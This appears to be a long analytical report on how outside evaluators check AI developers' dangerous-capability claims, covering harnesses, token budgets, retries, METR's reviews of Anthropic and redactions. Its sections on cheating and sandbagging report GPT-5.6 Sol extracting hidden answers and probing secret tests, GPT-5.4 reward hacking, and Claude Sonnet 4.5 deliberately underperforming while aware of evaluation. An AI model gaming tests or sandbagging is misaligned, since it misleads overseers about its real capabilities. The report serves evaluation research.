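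On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst, while GPT-5.5's was only 6 points higher. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. ReAct also had a slightly different set of tools, so the way each harness organised the work may not explain the whole gap.

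Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the harder tasks, however, Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than Anthropic's two weaker models did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) fits the prediction better. On one coding benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the newer Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the range for the newer models covers only three harnesses, and models that already solve three-quarters of the tasks have less room to improve. This evidence is too weak to assume that the problem will go away as models get better.

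Other results on coding tasks are also mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found gaps of only 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, and all but the largest could have been due to chance. But some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens as others for each task solved. Under a tight token limit, the harnesses that used more tokens would presumably have scored much lower.

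A developer's own harness isn't always better than an outsider's. METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared their time horizons with those from METR's general-purpose harnesses. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. One likely reason the two products didn't do better is that people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

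Changing the harness can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. Reliability was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second figure is very uncertain.

None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability directly. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness uses compaction. Compaction condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so that the important information stays in the model's context. An evaluator whose harness lacked it would underestimate the model.

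### The token budget

The evidence on budgets is more direct, because much of it comes from AISI's cyber tests. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

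AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most relevant to severe harm.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. The best recent models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

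Larger budgets cost more but are still affordable at this scale. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive one less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

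More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using one simple harness. They raised the token budget above the level typical of published evaluations. They also let models submit more than one answer, and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

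| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens beyond the typical budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

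Extra tokens helped only slightly on the two software benchmarks, partly because the typical budgets were already large, at up to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a limit of 10 million tokens, even though the typical budget is only 16,000. When METR checked Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, quadrupling the budget to 32 million tokens also barely changed the time horizon.

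AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This makes it hard to apply the cyber results to biology. The LessWrong reviewers who suspected that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 too small a budget on a biological design task may be right, but a larger budget might have added little if the model couldn't tell good designs from bad ones. Evaluators could find out by raising the budget and checking whether the score is still rising when it runs out.

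### The number of attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Even with a score of 5%, a person who tried 20 times would probably succeed. If each attempt cost $10, the average cost of a success would be $200. AISI reports that Irregular has proposed using this measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to judge whether an attack is affordable.

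A score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model fails ten times out of ten. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

So a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about 25%. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on that rate down to 5%. METR usually makes six attempts at each task, which leaves the bound at about 39% for any single task the model never solves, though METR's overall estimates are much tighter because they combine more than a hundred tasks.

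Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task but often wrong for an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model averages 5% because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, repeated attempts will not raise its score. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

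Repeated attempts also help an attacker more if they can recognise a success. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, resubmitting added 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 when the models got no feedback. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but someone with 20 designs for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory, so a 64% chance that one of them works is less useful.

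Independent attempts can also waste effort if each one is too short. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. An evaluator testing newer models on a limited budget may therefore learn more from fewer, longer attempts, but its estimate of how often the model succeeds will be less precise.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

Refusals can lower a model's score. If a model could answer 60% of a set of virology questions but refused half the set at random, it would score 30%. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many attempts refusals affected, but its playbook gives no measurement of how much they lower scores. An evaluator could measure this by giving the same questions to the public and safeguards-off versions of a model. METR had both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol but did not publish such a comparison.

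There is also little public evidence of how much fine-tuning raises scores on dangerous tasks. OpenAI made a serious attempt to find out with its worst-case training of gpt-oss-120b, and the model stayed below the High threshold. Most outside evaluators can't do this kind of training on closed models.

These gaps matter because refusals and missing training can hide an ability that a larger token budget would not reveal. For example, a model that refuses every question will score zero even with 100 million tokens.

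### When the model cheats

Trying harder to draw out a model's abilities can also draw out cheating, which inflates the score. METR found this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests.

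METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, with the length of the task in human time on one axis and the chance of success on the other. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
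|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR trusts none of these figures. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a number far beyond what the tasks can measure. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and even the interval for the lowest estimate extends well past 16 hours.

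An earlier correction was smaller. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, according to OpenAI. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the attempts and disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking.

To check a developer's result, an evaluator therefore needs the developer's rules about cheating as well as the tasks, the model and the harness. Two evaluators with identical transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol could report time horizons more than 20 times apart if their rules about cheating differed. The evaluator may also need the exact prompts, because METR thinks their wording can influence how often a model cheats.

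Some of the cheating is informative. A model that breaks into the hidden files of a software test has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the software. Evaluators of cyber capabilities should probably record such attempts separately instead of just marking them as failures.

Five months after the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

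### When the model may be holding back

More effort by the evaluator may not help if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model would need some reason to do this, and it would have to detect that it was being tested, much as software in some cars detected laboratory conditions and fully applied the pollution controls only then.

OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo indicated to the model that a high score might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a test of strategic deception. These scores alone show little sign of sandbagging.

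The reasoning traces made the result less clear. In 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to sandbag, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it thought its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have recognised the test and given the honest answers that such a test rewards.

GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested and still did well, so the result has some value. But it suspected a test of its honesty, and a virology exam doesn't look like one. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence about how the model would behave in an ordinary dangerous capability evaluation where a high score had consequences.

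Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged, or strategically underperformed, and showed strong awareness of being evaluated. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness it had seen. Three months earlier, it had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Reading a model's reasoning traces is one of the main ways to look for sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and that the review also detected many cases of cheating. This check works only if the model writes down what it is doing, so clean traces don't prove that the model did its best. Fine-tuning on similar tasks is a partly separate check.

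### Maximum capability and controlled comparison

How hard an evaluator should push depends on what the result is supposed to show. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, separates claims about the most a model can do from claims about how models compare. (It also covers tests of safeguards, where the evaluator should match the resources of a plausible attacker.)

OpenAI says evaluators who make a claim about a model's maximum capability should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. For a controlled comparison, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every model and chooses the harness or set of harnesses in advance, so differences in the scores are more likely to come from the models.

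A controlled comparison can be fair and still underestimate every model in it. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of a standardised measure, and METR treats these figures as reasonable lower bounds in its paper on the method, according to Starace. A model that scores lower than another on a standard harness is therefore probably weaker, but either model could still be above a capability threshold that its score falls below.

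A comparison between models can also provide indirect evidence about a threshold. If a new model does no better than an older one under the same generous conditions, and there is good separate evidence that the older one is below the threshold, the new one probably is too. The conditions have to be generous because newer models often gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a small budget can make the two look equal when they aren't.

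This distinction affects what counts as a successful re-run. If a developer claims that a model scored 12% with a certain harness and budget, an outsider who gets 12% with the same set-up has confirmed that claim. If the developer claims that the model can't do the task, the same 12% confirms very little, and the evaluator should spend the effort on a better harness or a larger budget. An outsider who gets 30% with ten times the tokens hasn't shown that the developer's score was false, though the developer may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

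OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the harness, budget, number of attempts and elicitation methods, along with any checks for refusals, cheating and sandbagging. These items resemble parts of the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests.

### Does the developer's guidance help or steer the check?

OpenAI now gives outside evaluators specific advice for getting the best performance from its models, such as the set-up guide METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also asks evaluators who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex.

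There is a good case for this help. The developer knows which tools and settings the model encountered in training, and an evaluator with ten business days can't rediscover all of that. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, including choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures. Good guidance also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the evaluator used the model badly.

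But the guidance can also pass on the developer's mistakes. If OpenAI's own staff haven't found the best way to use a model for cyberattacks, an outsider who follows their guide will probably miss it too, and the second low score will look like independent confirmation of the first. A developer's own tools may not get the best results. In METR's comparison of harnesses, GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step, and may have done slightly worse.

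The developer's incentives also differ by subject. A company that sells a coding tool wants evaluators to see its model at its best on software tasks. It has less reason to share a technique that would raise a biology score past a threshold and delay a release. There is no evidence that OpenAI has held back such advice, but an evaluator who relied only on the company's guide could not tell if it had.

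On balance the guidance helps, if evaluators treat it as a minimum. OpenAI calls Codex a "common floor", which leaves evaluators free to try other harnesses. An evaluator checking a "not dangerous" finding should run the developer's recommended set-up and at least one of its own, give both enough tokens to see whether the scores level off, and report both results. If its own set-up scores higher, the developer's guidance was inadequate for that task. Publishing the guidance, except for details that would help attackers, would let other evaluators look for what it leaves out.

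## What happened when outside evaluators and developers disagreed?

Two evaluators who run the same test on the same model will rarely get the same score, so a small gap between an outsider's result and a developer's may mean nothing. The gap needed to show a real difference depends mostly on the number of tasks in the test.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 50% of 40 tasks, and an outside evaluator gets 65% on another 40 tasks of similar difficulty. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, where p₁ and p₂ are the scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks:

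z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 40 tasks each, the standard error is about 0.109 and z is about 1.4, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require to call a difference significant. If the model were equally likely to succeed under both evaluators, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. With 200 tasks each, the same two scores give a z of about 3.1, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

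Two results can differ substantially and still give a low z. With 40 tasks each, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −6 to +36 percentage points, so there may be a large difference that the test was too small to establish. Many dangerous capability tests are even smaller. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, which also gives a z of roughly 1.4. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better.

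An evaluator who re-runs the developer's tasks can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing totals. Say the model solved 20 of 40 tasks in the developer's run, and the same 20 plus 6 more in the evaluator's. All six differences go the same way, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But if the model solved 8 tasks only in the developer's run and 14 only in the evaluator's, the totals would still be 20 and 26, and chance could easily explain the difference. An evaluator who has only the developer's total can't tell these cases apart.

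### The o3 scores on FrontierMath

If chance can't explain a gap between the evaluator's and the developer's scores, the likely causes are differences in the model version, harness, token budget or scoring rules. The two sides may also agree on the scores but interpret the threshold differently.

Several of these causes may have contributed to a well-known gap between two scores for OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. With sets of those sizes, the gap is about four standard errors, so it was almost certainly not noise.

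Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and that differences in the test problems might also have affected the scores. The model had changed too, because OpenAI had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Both scores could be correct for the model and set-up that produced them, and the scores alone can't show how much each cause contributed. Epoch's score was more useful to someone deciding whether to buy access to o3, while OpenAI's was more useful to someone worried about the most the technology could do.

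### Two reviews that agreed with Anthropic for other reasons

The best-documented disagreements about dangerous capabilities come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR mostly objected to Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, and a significance test couldn't have settled the argument.

The mildest disagreement was over Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

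METR objected mainly to Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 behaves as people intend. If the model could tell that it was being tested, it might have behaved better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recommended looking more closely at whether the model could recognize tests and whether it was disguising misaligned reasoning.

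Anthropic wrote the original report on February 11 and sent METR a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the review of the revised version wouldn't know what had been wrong with the original.

METR raised a stronger objection in May, when it published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate" to establish this.

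The staff survey had weaknesses such as its 16 respondents and coarse answers, and Anthropic also followed up on the answers unevenly. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people who had answered "unlikely".

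Questioning only the worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

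METR also had an objection that a better survey wouldn't have resolved. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't fully automate research, the risk was low for now. But if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers. METR marked its agreement with Anthropic's reasoning on this point as "uncertain". It also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other dangerous fields.

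METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft of its review on April 14. By April 27, METR had written two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. The first correction was to state that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and the second was to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. METR again told readers to use its review of the original report.

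These corrections made the report more accurate but did not change its main argument. METR dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from the updated version, but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the inference from "no full automation" to "low risk".

Both reviews depended on evidence from after the model's release, which Anthropic couldn't have had when it released the model. In March METR gave weight to several weeks of public use without major incidents, and in May to several months without credible reports that the model was automating research. This is fair evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available to an evaluator who has to give a verdict before release or who is assessing a model that stays inside the company. METR wrote in May that, on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

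### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report addressed AI's effect on the speed of research more directly. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, noted that the company was less confident in the rating because the best task-based tests had become too easy.

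The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling in the pace of progress. METR calls this an early warning threshold.

METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

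METR seems right about this. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, so Anthropic hadn't reported a false number. But a reader who learns that a company is below a threshold of 2 could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. A measurement of 1.97 with this much uncertainty can't show which side of 2 the true value is on, and Anthropic's own staff had said so in the version the public didn't see.

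### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already working inside Anthropic when the August report came out. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

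METR reviewed and re-analyzed Anthropic's data but did not re-run the evaluations. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR plotted the scores against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, it could use the date on which most employees got access. The table shows the results as multiples of the pace before October 2025.

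| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The interval in the first row is too narrow as an estimate of the true pace because it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Most of the range in the second row comes from changing the assumptions about task difficulty, and METR said that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

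METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The two explanations imply quite different rates of actual progress at Anthropic.

The unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. He gives an estimate of about 1.7 from an earlier Claude Haiku system card and says it rose to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. An outsider could therefore have analyzed the public data correctly and still disagreed with METR.

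METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This guess is much less certain than the measurement of the pace. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The team itself wasn't unanimous about the overall estimate of 2.

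It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) lists this among the assessment's limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but still considers the central finding significant. He notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

### Twelve times faster or twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls were about individual productivity, while METR's factor of 2 was an estimate of how fast the models were improving, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

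*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how both could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. She argues that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double.

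Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays on its old path, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. The speedup of 2 to 3 times here therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and arrives at about 10 times.

Her figure is close to the 12 in the polls, though she calls it very uncertain. The agreement is weak confirmation, since a different exponent would give a different answer and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. But the calculation shows why someone checking a claim about "speed" needs to ask what is getting faster.

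### Had the models crossed the threshold?

On November 5 METR published its assessment together with a new review of Anthropic's August claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

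Much of this disagreement is about the policy's wording. In Cotra's summary, the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible explanation for it. She thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

Suppose METR's central estimates are exactly right, so that progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Treating the factors as multiplying together, AI's own contribution is

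2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the speedup from AI at about 1.7. Under the wording Cotra describes, the threshold has been crossed, because overall progress has doubled and AI is the main reason. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace, 1.7 would fall short. Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up its research, which is closer to the second reading, so a company could truthfully make that statement after crossing its own threshold.

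The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly for part of that time. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, so if an earlier, faster period counts, the multiple would be smaller than METR's.

The interval around the main estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could say with confidence whether the models were above or below 2. "Plausible" is about as strong a word as the public evidence allows for the July models. A flat statement that the company hadn't reached the threshold is harder to defend, particularly since the threshold exists to give early warning. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

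The answer affects Anthropic's duties as well as its reputation, because the policy can require a full outside review only for a model over this threshold. In August, Anthropic had decided that none of its models had crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions covered more than half of the evidence it had found most informative, including key intermediate measures of research progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

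In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency. By November, METR had seen estimates of this kind but could not show them to anyone.

Despite the redactions, readers can see from the AECI figures and the alternative analyses that the pace has probably increased. But the redactions largely hide METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, as Cotra notes, and they also largely hide its analysis of bottlenecks. Those parts matter most for predicting what happens next.

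The hidden evidence wasn't conclusive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it all together. Another evaluator might have reached a different estimate from the same documents. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR disclosed several facts that bear on how far to trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR reached any conclusion, Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

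The notices at the top of both November documents allow Anthropic to redact any non-public information. The access program Anthropic announced on October 15 allows only narrow redactions, but METR had begun this work two months before the announcement.

METR's review of the misalignment section in the same August report came out on October 20, under different terms again. Jurkovic and colleagues had also started before the announcement, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic had held a veto over the May review as well. It redacted nothing in either review.

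The two reviews that Anthropic could have suppressed appeared in full, while the assessment for which METR had stronger rights lost most of its best evidence. The most likely explanation is that the assessment contained far more information that a competitor would want. Narrower terms might not have changed much, because a rule that let Anthropic remove only information that could help competitors build better models would still cover much of the evidence on how Anthropic builds its own.

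### Anthropic's reply and Parliament's request

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the information was commercially sensitive and rival developers could use it to speed up their own research.

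Publishing a technique that doubles the pace of research might lead every developer to use it, so there is a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep the evidence from the public and from competitors. But that doesn't explain why nobody outside Anthropic and METR should see it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

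Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence. He asked for the report on those terms by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to see the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but still thinks the report was worth having.

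### Who decides

When METR and Anthropic disagree about a threshold, METR can publish its view, but only Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. McCandlish, who replied to METR in public, is one of those two people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, as thezvi noted, had not requested an outside review of the August report. A second reviewer's opinion would have had no more force than METR's.

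The redaction procedure was just as one-sided, because METR could tell readers about redactions but had no one to appeal to. Transluce can appeal within OpenAI over access and redactions, but its published terms include no process for settling disagreements about what the evidence means.

Correspondence worked well enough for factual mistakes. METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer, and expected the company to correct it. Anthropic could concede such a point with almost no consequences, but conceding that a model has crossed a threshold could bring new duties. On that question, the company has moved closer to METR's view without adopting it. It now "broadly" agrees with the November assessment and has told investors that it may soon meet the threshold, but it did not say in either statement that the July models had met it.

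Outsiders acted on METR's estimate more quickly. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, had shortened their timelines. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They based this partly on METR's guess of 80%, though Anthropic had removed most of the evidence supporting that figure.

Anthropic has also decided to pause the release of its next frontier model, according to an MP's question recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Neither the question nor the government's answer of December 3 links the pause to METR's work.

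## What do clinical trials show about checking a sponsor's own data?

Drug regulators also rely on the maker's own evidence when they decide whether a company may sell a drug. The company designs and pays for the trials, and often hires a contract research organisation to run them. Regulators rarely repeat a trial, because that could take years and would mean recruiting hundreds more patients. Instead, they try to make the company's data hard to manipulate and possible to check.

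### What replaces a repeat

Some safeguards apply before anyone knows the results. The company writes a protocol that names the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the protocol before the trial begins. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that this stops companies from hiding a trial from the agency or switching its outcomes afterwards.

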